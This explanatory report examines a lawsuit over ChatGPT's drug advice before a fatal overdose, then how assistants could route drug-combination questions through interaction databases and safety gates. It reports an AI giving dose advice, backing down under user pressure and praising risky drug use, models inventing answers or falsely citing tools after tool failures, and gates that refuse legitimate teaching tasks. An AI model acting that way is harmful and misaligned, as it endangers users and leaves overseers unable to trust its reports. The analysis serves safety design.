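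The parents also blame the way ChatGPT adapted to their son. They allege that its memory feature stored a note that he had a severe substance use disorder, and that the model used such details to personalise its drug advice instead of referring him for treatment. They say that it backed down when he objected to its answers, and that it could use only a limited amount of earlier conversation, so it no longer took past warnings into account. By the end he was sending about 1,400 messages a month.

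Accounts of what ChatGPT warned Nelson about partly conflict. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the plaintiffs' lawyers claim that it recommended the drugs without "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". The published logs do contain a warning of danger. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* gives a narrower version of the complaint, in which ChatGPT noted that the mixture could be risky but never told Nelson that it could be deadly. But according to PPC Land, the complaint also quotes an earlier message from the same conversation, in which ChatGPT described mixing sedatives to the point of nodding off as "how people stop breathing". The most defensible reading is that ChatGPT stated the danger in general terms, then failed to apply it to Nelson.

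The lawyers also say that Nelson died after following ChatGPT's advice, whereas SFGATE points out that he had been drinking and so had not followed it. Both accounts are incomplete. The advice applied only if no alcohol was involved, but Smolin said he would never recommend any amount of another depressant to someone using kratom. No one has proven that Nelson took the Xanax because of the reply, or that he would have lived if ChatGPT had refused.

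According to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026), the parents want damages and a court order. The order would mainly require OpenAI to shut down conversations about illicit drug use automatically, restore hard-coded refusals for dangerous medical advice, and suspend ChatGPT Health, a service launched in January 2026, until independent auditors have checked its safety.

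OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It told CBS News, for *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, that Nelson had used a version that is no longer available, that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", and that it had strengthened its safeguards with advice from clinicians. OpenAI didn't deny in its statement that the conversations took place.

Turner-Scott testified to Congress in September 2026 that ChatGPT had assured her son the combination was safe, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Her claim is stronger than the published log of the final exchange supports. No court appears to have ruled on the family's claims yet. In February, a San Francisco court grouped twelve other suits against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), but those mainly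 concern delusions and suicide. Matthew Bergman, one of the family's lawyers, told the Daily Journal that this was the first of several cases his firm had encountered in which false medical or scientific information caused the harm.

### Would a checker have helped?

Nelson's last question was about kratom and Xanax. If the checker had no record for kratom, it would have returned nothing, and an assistant could have wrongly presented that as a sign that the combination was safe. The warning ChatGPT gave, though flawed, would have been better. An operator who wants to cover such questions therefore needs a source that includes kratom, or a rule that treats it as an opioid when someone combines it with a sedative.

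If the database had a correct record, it would have described combining kratom with Xanax as dangerous, which ChatGPT had already done. A forced lookup could have made the warning more precise, but the model could still have recommended an amount afterward. That recommendation was the main failure in this exchange, and a better source of facts doesn't necessarily prevent it.

A hard gate might have stopped ChatGPT from sending this message as written. If the checker's record listed the combination as one to avoid, the software would have had to remove the suggested amount and the description of Xanax pleasantly smoothing the end of the high, because both weaken the checker's warning. The offer to add Benadryl would have needed a separate check. But a gate that only required a warning somewhere in the reply would have let the message through, because it contained one.

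The conversation two weeks earlier is better evidence for a gate. Nelson asked ChatGPT to leave out the dangers, and it partly complied. SFGATE reports that his stored history was full by the time he died, so his earlier conversations heavily influenced the replies. A checker would have returned the same entry whether or not he was anxious, and whether he had been chatting with the assistant for one day or 18 months. Under a hard gate, he couldn't have persuaded the assistant to leave that entry out.

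Even so, the gate would have lacked the most important fact, which was that Nelson had been drinking. Nothing in the published excerpt of that final exchange shows him telling ChatGPT this. The reply made its advice depend on whether he had drunk alcohol and left him to apply that condition late at night, when he was already intoxicated. A pharmacist would probably have asked about alcohol, and Smolin similarly criticizes AI for not asking the follow-up questions it needs to give medical advice safely. A lookup can't check a substance the user hasn't mentioned, but an operator could require the assistant to ask about alcohol and other sedatives before it answers any question about a drug like Xanax.

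An interaction record also doesn't show whether someone is having an emergency. Smolin said Nelson's blurred vision may have been an early sign that his nervous system was shutting down. He needed someone to assess his condition, which is a different task from looking up two substances. ChatGPT had treated the situation as an emergency earlier the same day, when the friend explicitly described an overdose, but it stopped doing so as the conversation went on.

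The case also involves an old model, GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. Virdi writes in *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose* that OpenAI announced it would retire the model in February 2026. SFGATE notes that, by OpenAI's own measure, the version Nelson used scored 32% on realistic health conversations and 0% on hard ones. Current models may well handle the same questions better. The logs are still useful for testing a design because they show a model giving a warning and undermining it in the same reply. A test that only checks whether the model detected the interaction would count that reply as a success.

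### Refusing or informing

Nelson's parents want ChatGPT to refuse. Their strongest evidence is the contrast in the logs between its early refusals and its later coaching. Once ChatGPT began to discuss drugs, it went beyond facts. It set out the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another, and it praised Nelson's plan to take more cough syrup next time as showing "good harm reduction instincts". A user could easily take that as permission. According to the complaint, OpenAI conceded in its own instructions that "presenting information alone may be influential". Refusal is also practical for a company, because it is easier to check that a model gave no advice than that all of its advice was sound.

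Rob Eleveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, told SFGATE that health products should use only vetted information and should not answer where they lack good information. For prescribed medicines, following this rule would be much like routing questions through an interaction checker. For kratom and most recreational drugs, there is so little vetted information that assistants following it would often have to refuse to answer.

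The opposing argument is based on the same logs, in which Nelson told ChatGPT in 2023 that he was worried about an overdose and could find little information online. The refusal gave him no usable warning and didn't stop him from taking drugs. Rhana Hashemi, a drug educator and Stanford researcher whom Virdi interviewed, argues that young people keep looking when institutions won't give them credible information, and may end up searching without an adult they trust. She says fear-based programmes such as D.A.R.E., long used in American schools, have often undermined that trust.

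Neither side can prove much from one death. Nelson came back to ChatGPT after being refused, so the logs don't show that refusal drove him to a worse source. They also don't show that a firmer refusal would have kept him safe, since he could have looked elsewhere. Hashemi's argument draws on experience with drug education, but neither it nor the parents' argument is based on a comparison of assistants that refuse with assistants that inform. A useful study would have to follow what people do after each kind of reply, which is difficult when much of the behaviour is illegal and private.

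The harm-reduction workers do not defend what ChatGPT did, however. Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, who founded the group Rebel Harm Reduction, told Virdi that it is a misconception that such workers can safely give dosing advice. Joshua White, founder of a support line for people using psychedelics, said that validation can help in some situations and be dangerous in others, and that people can sense the difference. He also worries that chatbots will give definitive-sounding answers about drugs that nobody has studied properly. By these standards, ChatGPT adopted the non-judgmental tone of harm reduction but showed little of the discernment it requires.

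An assistant can warn that taking kratom with Xanax can stop a person's breathing, and that alcohol makes this more likely, without recommending doses. It can also refuse to help plan drug use and still tell the user which symptoms need an ambulance. If it refused to discuss the drugs at all, people who are going to take them anyway would miss warnings that might protect them.

Automatic shutdown carries a greater version of the same risk. The friend who asked for help with Nelson's overdose was discussing illicit drug use, and that conversation contains the clearest good advice in the published logs. PPC Land describes the parents' demand somewhat differently from the Daily Journal, as automatic termination during medical crises. Either version could cut off someone who needs to be told to call an ambulance, unless the software displays that advice before ending the conversation.

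## How would the routing work, step by step, and where can it fail?

To check ChatGPT's last reply to Sam Nelson before sending it, software would have had to recognize a question about a drug combination, find every drug in the conversation, identify each one, look up each pair in an interaction database and make sure the reply included the result. A failure at any step can keep a warning in the database from reaching the user.

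Suppose someone tells an assistant that they take warfarin and simvastatin, and asks for recipes that suit both. Twenty messages later they write, "My shoulder aches and I can't sleep. Is Advil PM ok with my amioderone?" Advil PM, an American brand, combines ibuprofen with diphenhydramine, a sedating antihistamine. "Amioderone" is a misspelling of amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug.

### From a message to a list of drugs

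The software first has to recognise that a question is about combining drugs. This one is easy to recognise because it contains two product names and the words "ok with". If the same person had asked only what to take for a sore shoulder, a rule that looks for two drug names would have missed the question.

A trained classifier can catch some of these questions. *ECHO* (Külçe, Esen and colleagues, 2026) describes a health assistant that screens each message for danger before its language model replies. On 508 Turkish test messages, the classifier caught 90.6% of the unsafe ones. Those it missed tended to be serious questions that sounded routine. It screened for medical danger in general, but questions about drug combinations often sound routine too.

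The software then has to collect the substances. The latest message mentions only Advil PM and amiodarone, but the most dangerous pair is probably ibuprofen with warfarin, which the person mentioned twenty messages earlier. Sabel, Wingren and colleagues (2026), in *Medication counseling with large language models*, warn that models are more likely to ignore relevant facts as a text gets longer, especially facts in the middle.

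People also leave out drug names. *AskGLP1* (2026) collected patients' accounts of a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. It found that 43.1% of the side-effect reports it extracted from Reddit named no drug, so the software had to infer the drug from the forum where the post appeared. An assistant has no forum to infer from when someone writes "my blood pressure pill".

A stored medication list would help. ChatGPT users in the US can now connect their medical records, but OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns that a medicine may stay on the list after someone stops taking it. The list may also lack anything bought without a prescription. The assistant may also fail to consult the list. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* tells users to type "@Health" if ChatGPT doesn't use their connected data.

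### Matching the names

The software next converts the four names into standard identifiers. In the US these usually come from RxNorm, the National Library of Medicine's vocabulary of drug names. Exact matching handles misspellings too poorly for chat. *MixRx* (Surana, Saidock and Chacon, 2026) tested a plain lookup table, which worked every time for known combinations with perfect spelling and never for misspelled names. Allowing partial matches raised the success rate on misspellings to only 20%.

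Korpela, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *RxMap*, did much better by adding a language model. Their program finds the closest RxNorm match to a name and separately has the model list the active ingredients. If the match's ingredients agree with the model's list, the program accepts the match with high confidence. If they differ, it standardises both lists and compares them again. If they still differ, it searches RxNorm for entries that cover the model's list and marks the result as low confidence. On 22,624 medicine names from an American survey, the program recovered 96.4% of the correct identifiers, compared with 85.3% for RxNorm matching alone.

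Most of the remaining errors were in the low-confidence matches, so an assistant could ask the user to confirm those names. Some errors involved herbal supplements, which the program mapped to an active compound instead of the plant. The reference answers may also contain mistakes. For example, they list "DIPHEN-ATROP" as diphenhydramine with atropine, but it more likely stands for diphenoxylate with atropine, a diarrhoea medicine.

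A misspelling is most dangerous when it resembles more than one drug. "Amioderone" is closest to amiodarone, but loose matching could return amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug. Sabel and colleagues ran into this problem with a prototype that advises pharmacy customers on emergency contraception. When several terms matched what a customer had said, the model sometimes picked the first one or none. The researchers added a tool that returns every sufficiently similar term and instructed the model to ask the customer which one they meant.

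Correct drug names can also look like misspellings, especially when the drug is new. In *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell the two apart. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and equals 1 for a perfect method. The best F1 score was 0.859 on artificial typing errors but only 0.696 on unfamiliar names from nursing-home records, where real errors include "Zorfan" for the anti-sickness drug Zofran.

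### Looking up the pairs

RxNorm has a single identifier for the combination in Advil PM, so the software must split it into ibuprofen and diphenhydramine. That leaves five substances, and since n substances make n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, there are 10 pairs to check. Ordinary code can list every pair without error, but only for the drugs it receives. If an earlier step loses one of eight drugs, the list will lack 7 of the 28 pairs, and nothing in the output will show that they are missing.

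The lookup should return at least three important records: ibuprofen with warfarin, amiodarone with simvastatin, and amiodarone with warfarin. In the last pair, amiodarone slows the breakdown of warfarin. The person's doctor has presumably already dealt with the two amiodarone interactions, since amiodarone, simvastatin and warfarin are all on prescription.

Routing can fail because the database lacks a record, as earlier comparisons showed, or because the connection to it fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool and then gave it an unusable result. They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated something the result couldn't support or gave a false reason for not answering. Under a typical operator's instructions, 14.1% of replies were dishonest.

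Whether the replies were honest depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported the failure. When it returned an error, none of the replies under those instructions were dishonest. When it reported success but returned no data, 8.1% were dishonest. The rate rose to 18.6% for out-of-date results and 45.3% when a "redacted" label replaced the value, which could plausibly happen if an operator's licence didn't cover part of a record. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, and newer models may be more honest. But a checker that returns an empty list for both "no interaction" and "drug not recognised" creates this kind of unreported failure.

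Operators can reduce the problem with a one-sentence instruction. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to write whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED before answering, dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. A software layer can also check the results before the model sees them. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced tool faults into clinical tasks that models could otherwise complete. The models then failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the configuration. A layer that verified the tools' output raised the rate of safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points.

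### Filtering by patient facts

Before replying, the assistant could use what it knows about the user to remove irrelevant alerts. For example, it could drop a warning that applies only to people with kidney disease if a recent blood test shows healthy kidneys. The typical error is removing a warning that still applies. A filter that ignored every medicine the user had stopped would miss interactions with amiodarone, which can stay in the body for months after the last tablet.

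There is no good estimate of how often chat assistants would make this mistake. The rate would depend on how complete the user's information is, and most users won't know which details matter. A cautious filter would therefore remove an alert only when it has a specific fact that rules out the danger.

### Writing the reply and checking it

The model then has to put the result into words. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models use what their tools return. Its 1,000 tasks cover five professions, including medicine, where the tools cover drug information and interactions. In the 750 tasks that require a tool, the tool's value contradicts the one a model has probably memorised, so the answer shows which one the model used.

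Soni's results imply that 17 of the 19 models used the tool's result correctly in 91% to 99% of the cases where they called it. The other two, both older Llama models, did so in 83% and 60%. These rates cover all five professions, and the test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a reply undermines the result by softening it, for example by repeating "Major" and then adding that one night won't hurt.

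A final check should catch such replies. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), for example, one model answers a medical question, a second extracts the recommended drug, and a third searches for bans and withdrawals. If the third model finds one, it sends the answer back for another attempt. But one of the paper's sample outputs gives the verdict "SAFE" because of "No withdrawal status found", which repeats the mistake of treating missing information as reassurance.

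Checking a warning's meaning is harder than checking that it is present. Software can easily confirm that a reply contains the words "ibuprofen", "warfarin" and "avoid", but it can't easily tell whether the next sentence makes an exception. An operator would probably need another model to check that, and that model would also make errors.

### How the errors multiply

Listing the drug pairs and looking them up are deterministic steps, but a language model may do some or all of the others. It could match the misspelling "amioderone" to amiodarone on one occasion and to amlodipine on another, in which case the database would return a correct record for the wrong drug.

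To see how small errors add up, take 1,000 dangerous combinations and assume a success rate for each main step. The rates are illustrative, and each applies only to the cases that survived the step before:

| Step | Assumed success rate | Combinations still on course for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the question | 95% | 950 |
| Identify both drugs correctly | 97% | 922 |
| Find the interaction in the database | 90% | 829 |
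| Keep the warning in the reply | 98% | 813 |

The whole chain catches about 81% of the dangers (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.81), although each step succeeds at least 90% of the time. A perfect database would raise the total to 90%, and perfect recognition would raise it to 86%.

These assumptions are fairly generous. If the 97% applied to each name separately, both names would be right only 94% of the time, and the chain would catch 79%. If the checker instead had the 77.5% sensitivity that Classen and colleagues measured for interaction alerts in hospitals, the chain would catch 70%. But the chain could also do better than estimated, because failures may cluster. A vague, misspelled message about an obscure herb could fail at every step and still count as only one missed combination. If all the failures fell on the same questions, the chain would catch 90%, the same as its weakest step.

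### Warning when either method objects

Suppose the model alone catches 85% of dangerous combinations, compared with 81% for the routed check. An assistant that treated every empty result as a sign that the combination is safe, and suppressed the model's own warnings, would then miss more dangerous combinations than one with no checker.

The assistant could instead warn whenever either the model or the checker flags a danger. The model misses 15% of dangers and the checker misses 19%. If their misses are independent, about 3% of dangers get past both (0.15 × 0.19 = 0.0285), so together they catch about 97%.

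The model's and the checker's misses are unlikely to be independent, though. Models learn from many of the same case reports and labels that database editors use, so both may lack a poorly documented interaction. And if the software misreads a name and passes the wrong drug to both, neither can find the real interaction. If the checker also missed half of the interactions that the model missed, the combination would catch 92.5%. If it missed all of them, the rate would stay at 85%.

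Using both methods also increases false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 combinations, 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. If each method wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones, either method alone would raise 196 false alarms. If the false alarms are independent, at least one method flags 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36% of the harmless combinations, or about 353. Compared with the routed check alone, the assistant would catch about three more dangerous combinations but give 157 more false warnings. That may be worthwhile if the extra three are potentially fatal, but probably not if the false warnings lead people to stop taking medicines they need.

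### What the model can do in each design

With optional lookup, the developer gives the model a description of the checker, and the model decides whether to call it. *Experience Makes Skillful* (2026) describes a medical agent whose tools include an interaction checker for cases involving several medicines. In the Advil PM example, the model might be confident in its answer about amiodarone and reply immediately, without looking up warfarin.

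Soni tested models in this way, with instructions that explained when to use the tools. The 19 models skipped a necessary tool in 11.8% to 28.5% of tasks. GPT-5.4 Mini did so in 14.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 15.6%. Another small model, excluded from the main ranking, never made a valid call, yet some of its answers gave plausible values and cited the tool as their source. An operator should therefore check whether a lookup took place in the software's log, not from the wording of a reply.

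Skipping the checker can do harm because models are poor judges of which questions they can answer correctly without it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared whether each model needed a tool with whether it called one. The two didn't match for 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions, depending on the model. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found a similar mismatch on different tasks, in models that included GPT-5.5.

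Models also call tools unnecessarily. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models called a tool in 19.8% of cases where none of the available tools was relevant. A needless interaction lookup does little harm beyond the delay, unless it returns a trivial alert that the assistant then repeats.

The software can ensure that the checker is used for every drug combination question it recognises, either by calling the checker itself or by using a setting that requires the model to call it. But the model still writes the reply, and it may favour its own reasoning over the checker's result. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined errors in mathematics and found that, in every combination of model and dataset, at least 15% occurred because the model kept its own wrong answer despite a correct result from the tool. The paper also warns against accepting tool results blindly, which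 applies to drug databases too, since their ratings often conflict.

A hard gate bases the verdict on the database record instead of the model's output. In the simplest version, software turns the record into a fixed warning at the top of the reply, and the model writes only the explanation. A stricter gate also checks the explanation and blocks it or requests a new one if it contradicts the warning. In the example, the user would see a warning about ibuprofen and warfarin regardless of how the model rated the risk.

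Some evidence supports having software do the last step. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) studied models that fill in a checklist and then give a verdict, and found that the verdict often doesn't follow from the checklist. Having a program do the final calculation nearly eliminated this mismatch, though small models sometimes struggled to pass the checklist to the program correctly. A gate has the same weakness, because if the model gives it the wrong drug, it will enforce a warning about that drug.

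Gates can also block too much. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system that checks drugs against a short list of dangerous situations, such as anti-inflammatory painkillers for someone with bleeding in the gut. Depending on the danger, it refuses or inserts a warning. The system too often refused tasks that merely mentioned a drug while teaching or correcting misinformation. Researchers have also directly tested whether a gate or a forced lookup makes answers more accurate overall.

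### Which databases an assistant can use

Operators can choose from several commercial databases. Suppliers increasingly offer access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that links models to outside sources. MCP makes a database available to a model but doesn't by itself require the model to use it.

First Databank made its MedProof MCP service generally available in April 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in HIT Consultant that Artera, a communications platform that serves more than 100 million patients, is an early adopter. Pennic also repeats the promise that connecting a model to such a service virtually eliminates the risk of the model inventing an interaction. Soni's results don't support a claim that strong, because models sometimes skip a tool or ignore its result.

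In February, Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced a similar server for Medi-Span, another of its drug databases, but only for selected developers. In Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health pushes deeper into agentic AI to tackle medication workflows*, a company executive described interaction screening as one of the first uses and also mentioned checks on medication orders and for duplicate treatments.

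DrugBank, a Canadian database company, has connectors for both ChatGPT and Claude. Users need a paid account, according to its privacy notice, which took effect in April (DrugBank, 2026). This is a particularly limited form of optional lookup, because the user has to find the connector, pay for an account and connect it, and the model may still not use it.

The National Library of Medicine used to run a free public service that let developers look up drug interactions through RxNav, its drug information site, but it discontinued the service on 2 January 2024, according to its *FAQs*. The service drew on DrugBank's interaction data and a short list of high-priority interactions for electronic health records, which the library supplemented with drugs known to cause a dangerous heart-rhythm disturbance.

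An operator can still identify drugs for free with RxNorm but has to get interaction data elsewhere. One source is DDInter, an open academic database. In *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, the developer bcfeen offers a replacement for the library's service that combines DDInter with the high-priority list. Its free tier allows 100 queries a month. The project shows that a basic checker is cheap to build, but a developer's own post is little evidence of the checker's accuracy or of how long someone will maintain it.

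### Licences, updates and delay

Free access to a website doesn't necessarily include the right to copy its data into a commercial product. A commercial licence may restrict who can see the content, and some publishers write their content only for professionals. An operator therefore needs permission to display warnings to the public, and to store the records behind past answers if it wants to investigate complaints.

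Storing results makes a service faster but can leave its answers out of date. The National Library of Medicine's *Terms of Service* recommend that developers keep RxNorm results for 12 to 24 hours to reduce the load on the library's servers. A day's delay matters more for a newly discovered interaction than for the name of an old drug, so an operator might refresh interaction records more often than names.

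The library normally allows 20 requests a second from one internet address, or 100 with a free key. OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, which averages almost 500 people a second. If one in twenty asked one question naming two drugs, ChatGPT would need about 50 name lookups a second, and more at busy times. A large operator would therefore do better to install the library's downloadable version on its own servers.

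Matching names with a language model takes longer. RxMap needed about 3.7 seconds and roughly $0.0002 per name. Eight names would take about 30 seconds one after another, though software can process them at the same time and store the results. Storing them also makes the matching more consistent, since "amioderone" will lead to the same drug every time. But if the first match was wrong, every later user who makes the same typo will get the wrong drug until somebody corrects the stored match.

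Külçe and colleagues measured 4.8 to 8.8 seconds for a complete turn with their assistant, which calls tools to manage medicines and appointments. Users began to see text within three seconds because the assistant displayed its reply as the model wrote it. An assistant with a hard gate that checks the whole reply can't display text this way, because the user might read a dangerous sentence before the software removes it. It could instead display the fixed warning immediately and hold back the explanation until the check is complete.

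### Privacy and national differences

A lookup needs only the drug identifiers, so an operator can withhold the rest of the conversation from the database company. DrugBank states that its connectors do not collect users' queries or conversations, although it does collect a user identifier and, if available, an email address. But a list of drugs alone can reveal that someone has HIV or schizophrenia, and filtering by patient facts requires more personal information.

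The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers organisations such as healthcare providers and insurers. Companies outside that group largely set their own rules for health data, as a privacy lawyer explains in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). An operator can avoid sending data to another company by running the database itself. Külçe and colleagues designed their whole assistant to run on a user's own computer, but the owner of a commercial database might allow its data only on its own servers or the operator's.

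RxNorm is also an American vocabulary, and Korpela and colleagues acknowledge that their system focuses on English names from the US. Someone elsewhere may take a drug that American databases don't list, or a familiar brand with different ingredients. Flomax is a prostate medicine in the US, but an Italian company has used the same name for an anti-inflammatory drug, which would matter a great deal to someone on warfarin. The assistant therefore needs to know where the user got the medicine, which may not be where they are now.

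Developers could build checkers from each country's official drug documents, which would cover drugs that foreign databases lack. *DART* (2025) does this for Italy, but it uses a language model to decide, from summaries of the documents, whether each pair of drugs interacts. The one step that routing was supposed to make deterministic then depends on a model's judgment, unless experts review the results and store them as fixed records.

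### Do consumer assistants already do this?

No major consumer assistant appears to document a forced interaction lookup. OpenAI comes closest in its products for professionals. *Using Healthcare Public Data in ChatGPT and Codex* describes nine apps for clinicians and healthcare organisations, including RxNorm, official medicine labels and FDA safety data. None is an interaction checker, though labels often have an interactions section that a model could read.

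OpenAI's July 2026 launch post and its help page for the consumer health service explain how ChatGPT can use a person's medication list, but neither mentions checking the list against an interaction database. BenefitsPRO's *Microsoft joins AI health trend* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot Health draws on sources verified by the company's clinical team and on answer cards written by experts at Harvard Health. A reader can learn from a well-chosen article to avoid taking ibuprofen with warfarin, but reading it doesn't check all ten pairs in the Advil PM example. Either company could be running a database check without publicising it, but users then couldn't tell which answers it covers.

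## What happens when a model is given drug data or a safety gate?

Researchers have added web search, government lists, official drug documents and safety gates to language models to see whether the answers improve. The most useful experiments ask the same model the same questions with and without the addition, so that any difference comes from the addition. Not all the experiments do this, and the results depend heavily on how the model gets the data.

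### Web search finds more interactions and invents more

In the summer of 2025, Henry, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 83 lists of three to six medicines (*Large language models management of medications*). According to Lexicomp, 59 of the lists contained one interaction and 24 contained none. The model had to name the interacting pair or reply that there was no interaction. It answered each list five times from memory and five times with one web search allowed.

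Web search raised the average share of correct answers from 54.7% to 69.2%, but this average combines a large gain with a large loss:

| Lexicomp rating | Lists | Median share correct, memory | Median share correct, web search | Right all five times, memory | Right all five times, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (monitor) | 30 | 0% | 100% | 7 | 19 |
| D (consider changing therapy) | 23 | 80% | 100% | 10 | 20 |
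| X (avoid) | 6 | 40% | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| No interaction | 24 | 100% | 40% | 15 | 2 |

Search also made the answers more consistent for lists with a D interaction. The model gave differing answers to 13 of those 23 lists from memory and to 2 with search. Its answers for the harmless lists became less consistent with search, differing for 17 of 24 lists, up from 8.

Whether search helps overall therefore depends on how many lists contain an interaction. In this test, 71% did. Search raised the share of lists that the model got right all five times from 31% to 73% where there was an interaction, and cut it from 63% to 8% where there was none. If only one list in ten contained an interaction, search would reduce the overall share from 59% to 15%. At these rates, search improves the overall result only when more than about 56% of the lists contain an interaction.

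The false alarms probably have several causes. Far more web pages describe interactions than confirm that two drugs don't interact, so a search for two drug names mostly returns warnings. A warning may concern a related drug, or an effect too small to matter. A list of six medicines also contains 15 pairs, and each pair is another chance for a false alarm. The prompt asked for a pair or a flat "no interaction", so the model couldn't reply that an interaction was minor or doubtful. Henry and colleagues suggest sycophancy, presumably because someone who asks about an interaction seems to expect one.

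Some of the interactions counted as false alarms may be real, because the web includes other databases that list many pairs Lexicomp doesn't. The search answers came from a separate version of GPT-4o built for searching, so the search results may not explain the whole difference. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one may be better at judging weak sources.

A licensed database would solve part of the problem, because it can return an explicit A or B rating where a search engine returns a page of warnings. But it would also return many C ratings, and a model that treats any returned record as a reason to warn would still make the same mistake.

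### A government list, searched loosely

*Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (Bang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite error. The researchers connected GPT-4o mini, a small model, to the South Korean government's list of drugs that people should not take together. They asked it 100 questions in Korean about pairs of products. Half of the pairs were on the list, and licensed pharmacists had supplied the other half as safe.

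The model alone was right 51% of the time, and with the list it was right 79% of the time. (The abstract gives 89%, but the detailed results support 79%.)

The paper also reports F1 scores, which indicate what kind of mistakes the model made. Without the list, its accuracy of 51% and F1 score of 0.67 mean that it warned about practically every pair, safe or not. With the list, it warned about at most 2 of the safe pairs but missed 21 of the 50 dangerous ones, so its sensitivity fell from nearly 100% to 58%.

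The misses happened because the system searched by meaning and keywords instead of looking up the two drug names in a table. It converted the question and every entry in the list into strings of numbers that represent their meaning, and picked the entries whose numbers were closest to the question's. It also added entries that shared keywords with the question, ranked the results and passed the best ones to the model. When the search missed the right entry, the model usually concluded that the pair was safe.

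The same method worked better for questions about a single drug, finding 44 of 50 drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy and 44 of 50 that are unsafe for children. A question about two drugs needs an entry that matches both, and an entry about one of them with something else can be mistaken for it.

All 50 dangerous pairs came from the list, so an exact lookup would have found every one if it recognised the product names. This is some of the best evidence for making the lookup deterministic. "Retrieval", the usual term for fetching text for a model to read, covers both methods. A developer who reports that an assistant "uses a drug database" could also mean either.

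### Official documents for each drug

*DART*, the Italian project, avoided the search step by giving the model a summary of the official document for each of the two drugs. Another language model had written the summaries, each up to 450 words long. The test had 100 examples and asked only whether the two drugs interact. The researchers tried three small open models with and without the summaries:

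| Model | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with summaries | Positive predictive value alone | Positive predictive value with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 23% | 84% | 80% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21% | 46% | 75% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 30% | 84% | 78% |

The three models received the same information, but one used it well while another barely improved, so supplying a fact evidently doesn't ensure that a model will use it.

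The researchers also tested four free websites on the task. Drugs.com had a sensitivity of 81% and a positive predictive value of 70%, and the other three had sensitivities between 63% and 71%. LLaMA with summaries did about as well as Drugs.com, since a gap of three points means little with 100 examples. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are much larger, reached 79% and 77% without summaries. The comparison doesn't include larger models with the summaries, so it can't show whether the summaries would help a strong model.

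In the paper's example, the system correctly rated the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen as major. It explained that ibuprofen blocks an enzyme that breaks down warfarin, and recommended either avoiding the combination or closely monitoring INR. But INR tests don't reveal this pair's extra bleeding risk, as the Queensland Health table indicates, so monitoring INR could give false reassurance. A hard gate that checked only the severity rating would have approved the reply.

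Some evidence suggests that outside data help strong models less. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, published in 2025, tested five models on 91 prescribing errors of all kinds. Retrieval improved the accuracy of four, including the weakest, Gemini Flash, which scored 16% without it. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 51% without retrieval and 49% with it. That is a difference of about two errors, so retrieval seems to have had no effect on its accuracy.

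Today's models know far more than any of these, so a database has less to add. Excessive warnings are a bigger problem than missing knowledge. In the intensive-care test described earlier, GPT-5 raised nine warnings for every one that UpToDate rated as serious. A database that grades interactions by severity might reduce the excess, but none of the retrieval experiments above tested this.

*DrugRAG* has a different limitation. It retrieved evidence for pharmacy questions through Medical Chat, a service that itself relies on a language model, and acknowledges that this is not a neutral, structured database. Any improvement could come from the second model's knowledge, the references behind the service, or both.

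### When the model has to choose its tools

The systems above fetched the data automatically or had only one source to search. *MedAI* (2025) examined what goes wrong when a medical agent, TxAgent, must choose among a large collection of drug-data tools. One small model rewrites the question, and another compares the rewritten question with every tool's description and returns the ten closest tools. TxAgent then picks from those.

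Several faults recurred in the logs. TxAgent called the same tool repeatedly because it had the name of an input field wrong. It sometimes chose an unsuitable tool when a better one was among the ten. Some calls went through but didn't return the expected information. The FDA data tools also return only narrow parts of a label, so a broad question about a treatment could take several calls, any of which could fail. The researchers added a tool for DailyMed, the US government's collection of medicine labels, so that one call would return a fuller text.

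An interaction check needs much less flexibility than this. It always takes a list of drug identifiers and returns the records for each pair, so ordinary software can fill in the fields correctly every time. The faults in TxAgent's logs are a reason to have software make this call instead of the model, though they don't show how much accuracy would improve.

### Gates that block too much

*MDIA* has the clearest figures on how much a poorly targeted safety gate hurts a system's answers. TietAI, which built the system, tested it on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks from doctors' conversations with AI. Another model grades each answer against a checklist that doctors wrote.

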